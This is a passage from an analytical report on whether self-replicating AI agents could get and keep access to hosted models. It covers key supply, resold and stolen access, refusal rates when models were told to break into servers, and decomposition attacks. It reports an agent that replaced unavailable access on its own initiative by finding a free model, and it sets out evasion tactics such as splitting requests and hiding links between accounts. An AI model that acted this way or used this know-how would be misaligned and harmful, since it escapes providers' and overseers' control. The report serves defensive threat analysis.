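None of these experiments had an agent copy itself. Jones and colleagues also explicitly left for later work the case of a weak model that acts as an agent and repeatedly calls a strong one. The replication experiments did not test agents that call stronger hosted models, because Air and colleagues scored each model separately and Guan and colleagues barred their worm from using commercial models.

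The measured shares still allow a rough estimate for the earlier ten-step example. If the agent recovers a share *g* of the gap between its own 0.10 chance on a hard step and the hosted model's 0.90, its chance on each of the two hard steps is

0.10 + *g* × (0.90 − 0.10)

With the eight routine steps unchanged, its chance of completing all ten would be:

| Share of the gap recovered | Where the share comes from | Chance of completing all ten steps |
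|---|---|---|
| 0 | No help | 0.7% |
| 0.26 | Software repairs, weaker system decides when to ask | 6% |
| 0.68 | Software repairs, learned controller decides when to ask | 28% |
| 0.92 | Long documents, strong model divides the work | 46% |
| 1 | Perfect use of the hosted model | 54% |

Even the worst of these arrangements makes success about nine times as likely as working alone, although the weak model calls the stronger one rarely and late. Success rates still range from 6 to 46 percent with the same access to the same hosted model, so access alone would not predict how dangerous such an agent is.

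These figures are more illustrations than forecasts, because the shares come from whole tasks in different fields and may not apply to single steps in replication. The figures also assume that the hosted model answers every request. If it refused half of the requests for help on hard steps and the agent then tried those steps itself, a 46 percent chance of completing the sequence would fall to about 15 percent.

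## Whether a replicating agent can get and keep access

However well it delegates, an agent can't use a hosted model once the provider has closed the agent's account. A replicating agent needs access at the start and must keep finding it for as long as it makes copies. A person can provide the initial access in a few minutes by giving the agent an API key. It is much less clear that an agent could keep getting access on its own.

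At least six routes lead to a hosted model:

| Route | What the agent needs | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| An account in its own name | Payment and, for some models, an identity document | The provider |
| A person's account | A willing or inattentive owner | The owner or the provider |
| A reseller | Money, often in cryptocurrency | The reseller or the provider behind it |
| A pay-per-use service without identity checks | Money | The service or the provider behind it |
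| A stolen key | Someone else's credentials | The key's owner or the provider |
| A free endpoint | A service open to anyone | Whoever runs it |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks every customer for identification. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as of October 2026, the company may check a person, a business or both before an API customer can use certain models, features or programs. The person has to photograph an original government document and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital identity cards. A business supplies its legal name, address and, if asked, a registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records.

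A customer that fails the check keeps the access it already had. The check therefore affects which hosted models an agent can use more than whether it can use any. In the ten-step example, being limited to a weaker hosted model could cut the agent's success rate from 54 to 24 percent, which is still far higher than its rate without a hosted model.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for "a few use cases" as of August 2026. Customers may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or because of other safety and compliance measures. Individuals need a physical identity document and possibly a live selfie, and businesses must also give a registration number. Anthropic does not say whether it checks customers who use only the API, but the business checks suggest that it could check some of them.

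Sources differ on which users Anthropic asks to verify their identity. Okta, which sells login and identity software, describes an April 2026 announcement that Anthropic would verify some new accounts. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said in June that under a new privacy policy, Anthropic would request ID only from a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal. Anthropic may run both kinds of check. Either way, a new customer who attracts no attention may never be checked.

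An agent that faces an identity check has trouble passing it. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, found that models could set up machines at cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. Models have improved a lot since then, but an agent still has no passport or face of its own to photograph, so it would have to use false documents or persuade a person to take the check for it.

OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which matters more for replication than for a single agent. An agent with 50 copies would need 50 people willing to show their documents, or one verified account that all the copies share.

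### Government rules on identifying customers

In the United States, providers seem to be making these checks by choice. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from a company that sells identity checks, reports that the rule was still not final in May 2026. Once it is final, cloud companies would have a year to comply. They would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses, and find out who controls any customer that is a company.

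VOVE ID argues that the proposal would reach companies that sell access to models, but it has a commercial interest in a broad reading. The proposal covers services that supply computing resources on which customers can run software of their choosing. A rented server fits that definition well, but a model that only answers requests fits it less well, so the rule might do more to stop a replicating agent from renting machines than from renting a model. Limits on renting machines would still affect a harness-and-key replica, which needs a small server to run on, unless the agent could pass as an American customer.

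A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers". It targets Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, says a licence is needed when a data centre supplies such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule depends on the customer's nationality, and an agent would also have to make several hundred copies of itself to come near the threshold, since the 122-billion-parameter model in Air and colleagues' experiment needed only two GPUs.

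### Accounts that belong to other people

An agent can most easily get around an identity check by using an account whose owner has already passed it. The owner may want the agent to spread, as the creator of a Conway Automaton might when topping up its wallet, or may not look closely at how the agent uses the account. Verification does not stop the agent because the provider sees a real customer with a valid document, but it does give investigators the owner's name afterwards.

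An agent inside a company can inherit an employee's access. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, studied this risk at four AI developers. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) recounts that METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for ways a hostile version of Claude could run unnoticed. Agents there usually worked with an employee's ordinary tools. Rein found that these tools might let an agent start unmonitored cloud jobs with enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. Such a copy would not need a customer account.

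Rein also thought that a model taking enough actions to achieve anything significant would be caught within days, or at most weeks. To last longer, it would have to keep its credentials working, set up backup copies and avoid leaving traces in cloud logs and billing records. METR found that agents were poor at this kind of planning. The best internal models did little better than chance at telling effective ways of evading Anthropic's monitoring from ineffective ones.

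### Resold and stolen access

A reseller may be the most practical route for an agent that has money but no identity. Okta's investigators found more than half a dozen services offering hosted models for 70 to 90 percent less than the normal subscription price, and they believe these are a small part of the market. Many ask for no personal information and accept cryptocurrency. Some get their supply by opening accounts to collect the free credit that cloud companies give new customers. One service that resells Anthropic's models had 872 active users, and another had fewer than 1,000. Chinese-language services appear to be much larger, partly because people in China often cannot buy American models directly.

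Resellers are unreliable suppliers. The model's provider can close a reseller's accounts without warning, which cuts off every customer who depends on those accounts. The reseller can read all the prompts it handles and might sell them. It may also deliver a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A weak agent would have trouble noticing the substitution, so its success rate on hard steps could fall while it kept paying for the better model.

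Lawful services can also be easy to join. VOVE ID says that signing up for an AI company's API usually involves an email address, a credit card and a key. Qu and colleagues found services that take cryptocurrency instead of a card, and Bankless reported that Conway Cloud sold computing without identity checks. When a middleman holds the account, the model's provider may not know who the final customer is. In that case, the provider's strict rules are only as effective as the middleman's checks.

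Criminals also steal access. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, an article for the security company Sysdig, traces this crime from the first reports in May 2024 to an organised market by early 2026, in which thieves resell other people's access through messaging services. Morin gives no figures for the size of the market. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports that a software architect was billed $25,000 for use they had not authorised, and that one organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud.

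Kirk, who works in Okta's threat intelligence team, also examined a collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which appeared online in August 2026. It included thousands of working session tokens, which keep a browser logged in, for large technology and AI companies, but only dozens of working API keys. An agent would mostly want API keys, because they give programs lasting access. However, this was a single collection, and even a few dozen keys would be plenty for an agent that was just starting to spread.

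Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using any commercial keys it found, so their experiment doesn't show how much access a replicating agent could steal as it spreads. That would be useful to measure.

### Fraudulent accounts on a larger scale

The largest published case involves three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from commercial proxy services. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

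Each fraudulent account carried about 670 exchanges on average. Some must have carried many more, since Moonshot held 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic describes as hundreds of accounts. In Gu and Lin's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol needed about 176 calls for each long programming task when it did all the work. An agent that delegated fully at that rate would use up 670 exchanges in about four tasks. The controller that Sowietzki and colleagues trained asked for help 2.8 times per task, and at that rate 670 exchanges would last for about 240 tasks.

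Fraudulent access also extended quickly to new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Agents that buy access from proxy services would probably get a better hosted model just as quickly.

People ran all of these operations, though the thieves and resellers that Okta and Sysdig describe may automate much of the work. The proxy services had staff, and their customers included AI companies with large budgets. The figures show that providers' controls let through a lot of unauthorized use when people put money and effort into getting past them. They do not show that an agent could run such an operation, though it might be able to buy from one.

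Fake sign-ups are weaker evidence because many may fail. Okta logged over 105,000 automated attempts to register with one AI video company, from only 251 internet addresses. Kirk dates these attempts to a single month, but Okta's longer report dates them to a three-year period, so the average could be anywhere from about 90 to 3,500 a day. Okta doesn't say how many succeeded.

### What agents have found for themselves

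80,000 Hours describes one case in which an agent replaced lost access on its own initiative. In a METR test, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use GPT-3.5 for part of a task, but the account it had the password to had run out of credit. Opus reasoned that the scoring would depend only on the output, searched the web for someone offering a free AI model, and used that model instead.

This is a small version of what a replicating agent would have to do after losing an account. Nobody had told Opus to look for another supplier. But GPT-3.5 was several years old by then, plenty of free models could do its work, and Opus needed the model for only one task. Free access to a leading model is harder to find, and providers usually limit each user's usage. A replicating agent could probably find free help with routine steps more easily than with the hard steps for which it needs a hosted model.

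### How quickly an agent must replace its keys

Suppose that a working key lasts *L* days on average before someone revokes it, and that an agent with a working key obtains *g* new ones per day. Each key then yields *g* × *L* replacements over its lifetime. The supply lasts only if

*g* × *L* > 1

If each key leads to fewer than one new key on average, each generation of keys is smaller than the last, and the supply eventually runs out. Epidemiologists use the same threshold to tell whether an infection will spread.

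Take an agent that starts with 20 keys on separate accounts and gets one replacement every ten days from each, so *g* is 0.1. If a key is equally likely to stop working on any day, the expected number of keys after 30 days is 20 × *e*^(30 × (*g* − 1/*L*)):

| Average life of a key | *g* × *L* | Expected keys after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 2 | 90 |
| 10 days | 1 | 20 |
| 5 days | 0.5 | 1 |
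| 2 days | 0.2 | Almost none |

If the average life of a key is cut from 20 days to 5, the supply of keys shrinks to almost nothing instead of growing rapidly. In principle, a provider could end the supply this way without blocking any sign-ups.

Identity checks lower *g* instead, by making new accounts harder to get. Halving *g* or *L* has the same effect on the product, but faster revocation probably has a further benefit, because an agent needs time with a working model to earn money or look for its next key. If every key lasts exactly five days and the agent spends the first two setting up, it has only three days to find replacements and gets 0.3 per key instead of 0.5.

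Chance also matters when an agent has few keys. Even if *g* × *L* is 2, an agent with one key may lose it before finding another. In this model, an agent that starts with one key has a 1/(*g* × *L*), or 50 percent, chance of eventually running out. With five independent keys, the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The best time for a provider to act is therefore early, while the agent has few keys.

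The condition doesn't apply to an agent with an outside supplier. If a sponsor provides one key a week and each key lasts two weeks, the agent will have two working keys on average, even if it never finds one itself. Faster revocation still helps, since halving the life of each key halves the number in use, but there is no key lifetime below which the supply collapses.

No one has published a measurement of *g* for an AI agent. The proxy services that Anthropic describes must have kept their own *g* × *L* at about 1 or higher for a time, since one held 20,000 accounts at once, but paying customers financed the replacement accounts. The evidence on *L* is rough. Some victims of stolen keys seem to have noticed the theft when the bill arrived, which could take weeks. Spending caps and alerts would shorten that time for heavy use but would do less against an agent that asked only a few questions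 a day.

Some defences reduce *L* without anyone having to notice the misuse. Okta recommends that providers replace permanent API keys with short-lived access tokens. A thief who copies such a token loses access when it expires. But an agent that controls the whole account could keep requesting new tokens, so short-lived tokens work better against stolen access than against fraudulent accounts. Providers can also close accounts based on the content of requests, but how well this works depends on how well they recognise a replicating agent's requests.

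### Why copies on one account fail together

When a provider closes an account, every key issued under it stops working at once. This is why the 50 copies in the earlier example, which shared one account, either all survived or all failed. Copies on one account also share its balance and usage limits, so if one copy gets stuck in a loop and spends all the money, the other 49 stop too.

Separate accounts help only if the provider cannot link them. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it used request metadata to trace some accounts to particular researchers. Copies of one agent would tend to share similar traits, since they run the same harness and may pay from related wallets. If the provider can link five accounts and close them together, the agent is little better off than with one, and its risk of losing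 all access rises from about 3 percent back towards 50. Buying through a reseller can hide these links from the model's provider, but then all the copies depend on the same reseller.

Timing matters most for a harness-and-key replica, because without a hosted model it cannot work out where to find another. It must therefore have a replacement before it loses access, and could keep a spare key in its files.

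### What renting costs and what agents earn

An agent that pays for its access must also earn enough to keep paying. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes an Epoch AI programming test in which one run lasted 19 days without human involvement and cost $2,600, or about $137 a day. In Gu and Lin's results, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2.11 for a task that typically took 25 minutes, or about $120 a day of continuous work. When a small local model does the reading and testing, the hosted model's bill falls to about $27 a day, partly because each task takes longer.

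The most encouraging income Qu and colleagues found was $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. That would cover only a fifth of the $137 daily cost. It would just about cover the $27 daily cost, but leave almost nothing for servers or the next copy.

These costs are falling fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, citing a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, says that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year. If an agent's work stayed the same, a bill of $137 a day would fall to about $11 after a year at Epoch AI's rate, or $27 if costs fell 5-fold. It would drop below $29 a day in seven months to a year.

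That calculation is probably too favourable to the agent. The estimates hold performance constant, so they apply to an agent that needs only today's level of help. If it needs the newest hosted model to get past improving defences, its costs may hardly fall. Cheaper models also lower costs for every other agent selling the same work, and competition is likely to push down prices.

Cheaper access doesn't help an agent that earns nothing. According to 80,000 Hours, METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made $0 in all four runs. Four days is a short time to start a business, and stronger models have come out since. But Opus 4.7 started with far more money than most of the self-funding agents in earlier accounts, so a lack of capital doesn't explain the result. METR found more generally that agents do well when they get quick, clear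 feedback on each attempt and much worse when the work requires judgement, as making money usually does.

Illicit access would lower these costs. A stolen key costs the agent nothing to use, and one of the resellers that Okta investigated charges 5 to 15 percent of the official price. At that rate, $137 of use a day would cost between $7 and $21, which an income of $29 a day would cover. But the agent's keys could stop working at any time, and the reseller's low prices depend on free credits that cloud companies could restrict.

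## Whether providers can recognise and refuse the requests

A provider can close an agent's account over its requests only if it recognises them as part of replication. This is difficult because ordinary customers routinely need help with most of the same steps, such as renting servers, installing agent software, moving model weights between machines and understanding error messages. An agent copying itself would ask much the same questions as an engineer setting up another copy of a company's customer-service agent.

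Providers have built their safeguards mainly around harms such as weapons, hacking and fraud, where the danger is usually visible in the request or the answer. With replicating agents, the danger depends mostly on who is asking and what they do with the answer, and the text of a single request may not reveal either.

### Which requests stand out

A few subtasks do overlap with harms that providers already look for. This is a rough sorting, assuming that the agent asks about each subtask separately:

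| Subtask | How the request looks | Safeguards that might react |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a server and installing software | Routine technical support | None |
| Repairing a crashed model server | Routine technical support | None |
| Moving a public model to another machine | Routine for people who work with AI | None |
| Passing an identity check with false documents | Fraud | Fraud |
| Using other people's API keys | Theft | Fraud and hacking |
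| Breaking into a machine | An attack or a security test | Hacking |
| Planning copies that resist shutdown | Unusual, though researchers and novelists also ask | Varies by provider |

How easily a provider can recognise a replicating agent depends on how the agent spreads. An agent that breaks into machines has to ask the hosted model for help that hacking safeguards cover, unless its own model can do the break-in. An agent that pays for its servers might never send a request that looks harmful, but it needs money, which few agents have managed to earn honestly.

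Other signs of replication appear outside the requests. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-server processes and network scanning. Cloud companies and machine owners can see these signs, but a model provider cannot unless the agent includes its logs in a request. The signs can also look like normal work, since AI companies routinely move large models and start GPU servers. The agents in the experiment varied their transfer methods and settings from run to run, so no single pattern would have caught them all. Each copy also took at most an hour, while the median time to detect an intrusion was 10 days, according to the security firm Mandiant, which Air and colleagues cite.

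### What hosted models refused when asked openly

In the same experiment, the prompt told each model to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. Hosted models often went ahead:

| Model | Released | Runs | Refused | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 14% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 10% | 29 |
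| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 6% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 33% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 56% | 12 |

OpenAI's models refused more often with each release, while Anthropic's showed no clear trend. Refusals made GPT-5.4 less useful than the smaller, open-weight Qwen3.6-27B. The two models matched when Air and colleagues excluded refusals, but across all runs GPT-5.4 produced a working copy 15 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for Qwen3.6-27B.

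These rates may overstate how often the models would refuse to help with replication itself. When the Qwen models refused, they usually cited "unauthorized access", which suggests that the break-in, not the copying, triggered the refusal. The experiment did not test a request to copy an agent onto a legitimately rented server, which the models would probably refuse less often.

The refusals were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 percent of runs against the first server, none of 114 runs against the second and 78 percent against the third. Some prompts presented the job as a competition, a benchmark or a safety test, and Air and colleagues found that this framing could change whether a model refused. A model's overall refusal rate therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts.

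An agent can also repeat a refused request. GPT-5.4 would refuse three identical requests in a row about 18 percent of the time if its refusals were independent. But each open request gives the provider another chance to notice the agent and close its account.

### Why single steps get through

A model's refusal of an open request for help with replication is weak evidence of how it would respond to a single step. An agent can keep the goal in its own model and send a hosted model only the log of a crashed server. The hosted model then has no reason to refuse, however well its developer trained it to reject requests for replication.

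In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how much refusals fall when a task arrives in pieces. They wrote 253 harmful office tasks, such as falsifying audit records or stealing data, and had seven AI agents attempt each one both whole and as a series of subtasks. They wiped the agents' memory of the conversation after each subtask, as if each subtask had come from a different customer.

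Six of the seven agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96 percent of the tasks they received whole. When the tasks arrived in pieces, the same six refused at least one piece in only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of cases. They fully completed 43 to 68 percent of the divided tasks, compared with at most 2.8 percent of the whole ones. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in carrying out the work.

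Tasks had six pieces on average, so if refusals were independent, these results correspond to refusing about 1 to 3 percent of individual pieces. A 3 percent refusal rate would barely affect the earlier ten-step example, where an agent with perfect handling would complete the sequence 51 percent of the time instead of 54 percent.

Three filters that inspect requests separately from the model did no better. Given the pieces one at a time, they labelled about 97 percent harmless. That was arguably the correct label, since Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks so that each piece would be harmless alone. The results therefore cover only tasks that divide cleanly into harmless pieces, and many harmful tasks may not. Replication probably does, at least when the agent rents its machines.

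In the same study, a small open-weight model with its refusals removed attempted every whole task and completed none, which shows why an agent would call the hosted model.

### Malware that called models while running

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes two malicious programs that relied on different kinds of model provider.

PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google found in June 2025, used a built-in key to ask Google's hosted model Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. It also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, so it resembles an early, crude version of a replicating agent that calls a hosted model. PROMPTFLUX was still experimental. Its author had switched off the function that would have installed the new code, and the samples could not compromise a victim's device. Google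 disabled the assets associated with the malware and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini and the filters around it.

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine to collect documents and information about infected computers. The program prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to write the necessary commands, then ran them without checking them. It reached the model through the hosting company Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens.

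Google could cut PROMPTFLUX off from Gemini completely, because Gemini runs only on services that Google controls or supplies. Hugging Face could revoke PROMPTSTEAL's tokens, but the operators could find another company that hosts the same Qwen model or run it themselves, since a 32-billion-parameter model fits on one data-centre GPU. For the same reason, Alibaba, which developed Qwen, could not withdraw the model. Closing an account therefore hinders an agent most when no one else offers a model that can do the job.

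| | PROMPTFLUX | PROMPTSTEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini, a hosted model | Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model |
| Who received the requests | Google | Hugging Face |
| What closing the account removes | Access to Gemini through that account | Access through that company |
| What remains available | Other accounts, until Google finds them | The same model elsewhere or on the operators' own machines |

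PROMPTFLUX's requests were also easy to recognise once someone looked, because they openly asked for ways to evade antivirus software. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described later malware called HONESTCUE, which asked Gemini for a short program to download and run a file. This request was harder to recognise as malicious because it could also come from someone writing an ordinary software installer, and Google judged it "not malicious in its own right". HONESTCUE, probably the work of one person or a small group testing an idea, is the clearest real example of malware giving a harmless-looking subtask to a hosted model.

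HONESTCUE used fixed requests written into its code. Once a provider has a sample of such a program, it can search its records for the same wording. A replicating agent would write a new request for each problem, so a search for exact text would find much less.

The May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), shows how attackers prepare for losing an account. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, prompted Gemini with a description of the phone's screen to find out where to tap. Its operators could replace its Gemini keys remotely, without reinstalling it. Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY, but a program designed this way can resume as soon as its operators supply another key. These operators are the outside sponsor in the earlier model of key supply.

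### How much help misusers give away

Requests to a hosted model sometimes include details that let the provider identify the operation behind them. Google's 2025 report describes an Iranian government-backed group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. An agent that sends a hosted model its full record to get better help risks exposing its own operation in the same way.

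The 2025 report also describes people who were refused help and then got it by giving an innocent reason for asking. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless from someone whose reason was true. To tell an honest customer from a dishonest one, a provider needs information about the customer that is not in the request.

Criminals seem to find hosted models worth these risks. Google reported in February that Xanthorox, a toolkit sold to criminals as a private, self-hosted AI, actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it had identified. Its investigators say attackers "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones instead. This is some evidence against the view that malicious agents will soon avoid hosted models. However, running a downloaded model is much easier than developing one, and open-weight models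 have improved since the report.

SecurityBrief reports a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's September update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). An intruder used an exposed access token to enter a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services there, started new machines and asked for a larger GPU allowance. To the provider, much of this would look like an established business customer expanding its use of AI. The intruder obtained both a model and computing power, the two main things a replicating agent has to find.

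In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from basic prompting to systems in which several agents work autonomously. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that the tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. Those traces help investigators at the victim's end, but not necessarily a model provider, which may see only the requests.

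### When a provider cannot tell which accounts belong together

A provider that knows which requests come from the same customer can track what that customer has received and refuse the last piece of a harmful task. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the provider doesn't know this.

Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a program that would be harmful once assembled. The accounts might belong to three strangers who never share their answers, or to one attacker who combines the answers on a private machine. The provider receives the same requests from the same accounts in the same order either way, so any filter it applies to those requests, however good, must treat the two cases alike.

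The provider can still block one necessary part for everybody, at the expense of ordinary users who want that part for harmless reasons. Sun and colleagues prove that if the attacker's requests are indistinguishable from ordinary ones, and the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest success rate to which the provider can hold the attacker is

1 − *B*/*D*

*B* is the number of ordinary requests the provider is willing to block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In their data, *D* was 17.5 percent of the ordinary requests for the same functions. A provider willing to block 1 percent of them could therefore reduce the attacker's success rate only to about 94 percent.

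The provider does much better if ordinary users form stable, recognisable groups. If nearly all requests for a certain function come from long-standing customers and the attacker uses new accounts, the provider can serve the customers it knows and block the newcomers. In Sun and colleagues' most favourable grouping, blocking about 0.8 percent of ordinary requests was enough to stop every single-attempt attack.

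This advantage shrinks quickly when attackers can retry. With the same favourable grouping and at most 1 percent of ordinary requests blocked, attackers succeeded 37 percent of the time with two attempts at each part and 92 percent with sixteen. Attackers also learn from each attempt which requests get through, while the provider can't tell from a block whether the requester was an attacker.

### How existing defences performed

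Sun and colleagues then tested practical defences on 91 cybersecurity programming tasks. In their setup, which closely resembled occasional delegation, a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model that could not do a task alone divided it into requests, sent each one to a hosted service that refused the task as a whole, and assembled the answers. This worked for 262 of the 491 tasks they screened, which is evidence that a fairly small model can delegate when the task divides into well-defined pieces. The main test used the 91 tasks for which they also had enough ordinary requests for the same functions. There were 11,393 of these ordinary requests in all.

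Each defence was allowed to block at most 1 percent of these ordinary requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. All ten policies compared either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many requests. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99 percent of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

Knowing who would combine the answers would have helped much more than understanding the requests better. One special policy was given the exact function that every request would supply, information that no real filter has, and it still had to block about 22 percent of the matching ordinary requests to stop every attack. Another also had information about who would combine the answers, and it stopped every attack without blocking any ordinary requests.

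Defences worked better when few ordinary users wanted the same functions as the attacker. When ordinary requests were as rare as the attacker's, one defence held attackers to a 40 percent success rate on their first attempt, though they reached 84 percent with five attempts. This suggests that replication would be harder to detect, since questions about servers and software installation are among the most common that providers receive.

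The study's tasks were synthetic, and the researchers had to invent the patterns of accounts because no public data show how ordinary users' requests group together or who shares answers. The attackers in the model could also open as many unconnected accounts as they liked, but a replicating agent with a handful of keys and one payment wallet is in a weaker position.

The study also counts an attack as successful once the attacker has all the pieces, but a replicating agent needs more help each time it makes a copy or runs into a new fault. A provider that recognises the agent after five days is too late to stop the first copies but can still cut off help for later ones. Slow recognition can therefore help against replication even where it would not stop someone who wanted a single dangerous answer.

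### Remedies that do not depend on reading requests

Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need information or constraints from outside the requests, such as reliable links between accounts and people, costs for opening new accounts, and control over how customers use the answers.

Identity checks, payment records and a customer's history can help providers link accounts. They can be useful even if they don't exclude every agent. If 50 copies share one verified person's account, the provider can see all their requests together and can notice that the same customer keeps setting up the same software on new machines. However, every honest customer gives up some privacy, and some people lose access because they cannot pass the checks.

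Charging for new accounts would cost an agent that opens many of them far more than an ordinary customer. If an account cost $20, an ordinary customer would pay once and hardly notice. An agent that opened a new account for every request would pay $56 per task, at the 2.8 requests per task that Sowietzki and colleagues' controller made. It could save money by reusing accounts, but the provider would then have a longer history to examine for each one. A stolen account avoids the charge, so this remedy works only if customers' keys are well protected.

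Controlling the answers is harder in the case of replication. A provider can run code inside its own closed workspace and limit which outside machines the code can reach, which could stop an agent that works entirely there from setting up a copy elsewhere. But if the provider returns a three-line fix as text, the agent can run it on any machine it controls.

### Giving different customers different safeguards

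Some providers vary their safeguards by customer. In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI takes a milder approach and gives customers access to certain models and features once they pass an identity check.

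Sun and colleagues' result helps explain why this could work. Security professionals make requests that look like an attacker's. If most of them move to an approved service, they become the stable, recognisable group that makes a useful defence possible. The provider can then refuse the same requests from everyone else while harming fewer legitimate users. For example, if 1,000 legitimate customers need help breaking into test systems and 950 of them have approval, refusing everyone without approval would affect 50 legitimate customers instead of all 1,000.

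Tiered access mainly makes hacking harder for a replicating agent. An agent using Fable to plan a break-in would meet safeguards that an approved organisation using Mythos would not. But no provider could reasonably make customers apply for help with a crashed server, because almost every software company needs it. An agent that rents its machines could get most of what it needs from the ordinary tier.

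The approved tier also becomes a more valuable target. An agent running inside an approved organisation, or holding one of its keys, would get the stronger model's help with fewer restrictions. Short-lived keys and limits on what each employee's agents may do would reduce this risk. Providers could also examine approved customers' use more closely, since there are fewer such customers and they have told the provider what work they plan to do.

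### Whether the least strict provider sets the level for all

An agent does not have to accept one company's refusal. For each step, it can choose the provider with the highest value of

(1 − refusal) × *q*

where *q* is again the hosted model's chance of solving the problem. In Air and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's refusals would have done little to stop an agent that could also use Claude Opus 4.6, which was both more capable and less likely to refuse. Strictness at one company protects against replication only as far as its model is better than the models available elsewhere.

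But the least strict provider does not fully set the level either. Suppose the two hard steps in the ten-step example are repairing a model server and breaking into a machine. A strict provider's model would succeed at either step 90 percent of the time, but the provider always refuses to help with the break-in. A lax provider refuses nothing, and its model succeeds 60 percent of the time. The agent's own model succeeds 10 percent of the time. The agent's chance of completing all ten steps depends on which providers it uses:

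| Providers the agent can use | Repair | Break-in | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strict one | 90% | 10% | 6% |
| Only the lax one | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| Both | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| Both, if the strict one refused nothing | 90% | 90% | 54% |

The strict provider's refusals lower the agent's success from 54 to 36 percent, even though a lax provider exists. But 36 percent is still higher than the 24 percent the agent could reach with the lax provider alone, because the strict provider helps with the repair, which looks harmless. Jones and colleagues warned about this combination, and no single company can prevent it by improving its own refusals.

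The lax provider can be a company that hosts open-weight models, or an agent with enough GPUs can run such a model itself. Open-weight models trail the leading companies' hosted models in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so refusals by those companies may delay an agent's capabilities by about that long. The delay gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, but it shortens if open-weight models continue to catch up.

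### What providers could tell each other

If an agent divides its requests between companies, each company sees only part of the record. Google's May report describes a hacking group linked to China that used publicly available software to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. A sudden change in one customer's behaviour might be visible only to someone with all three companies' records.

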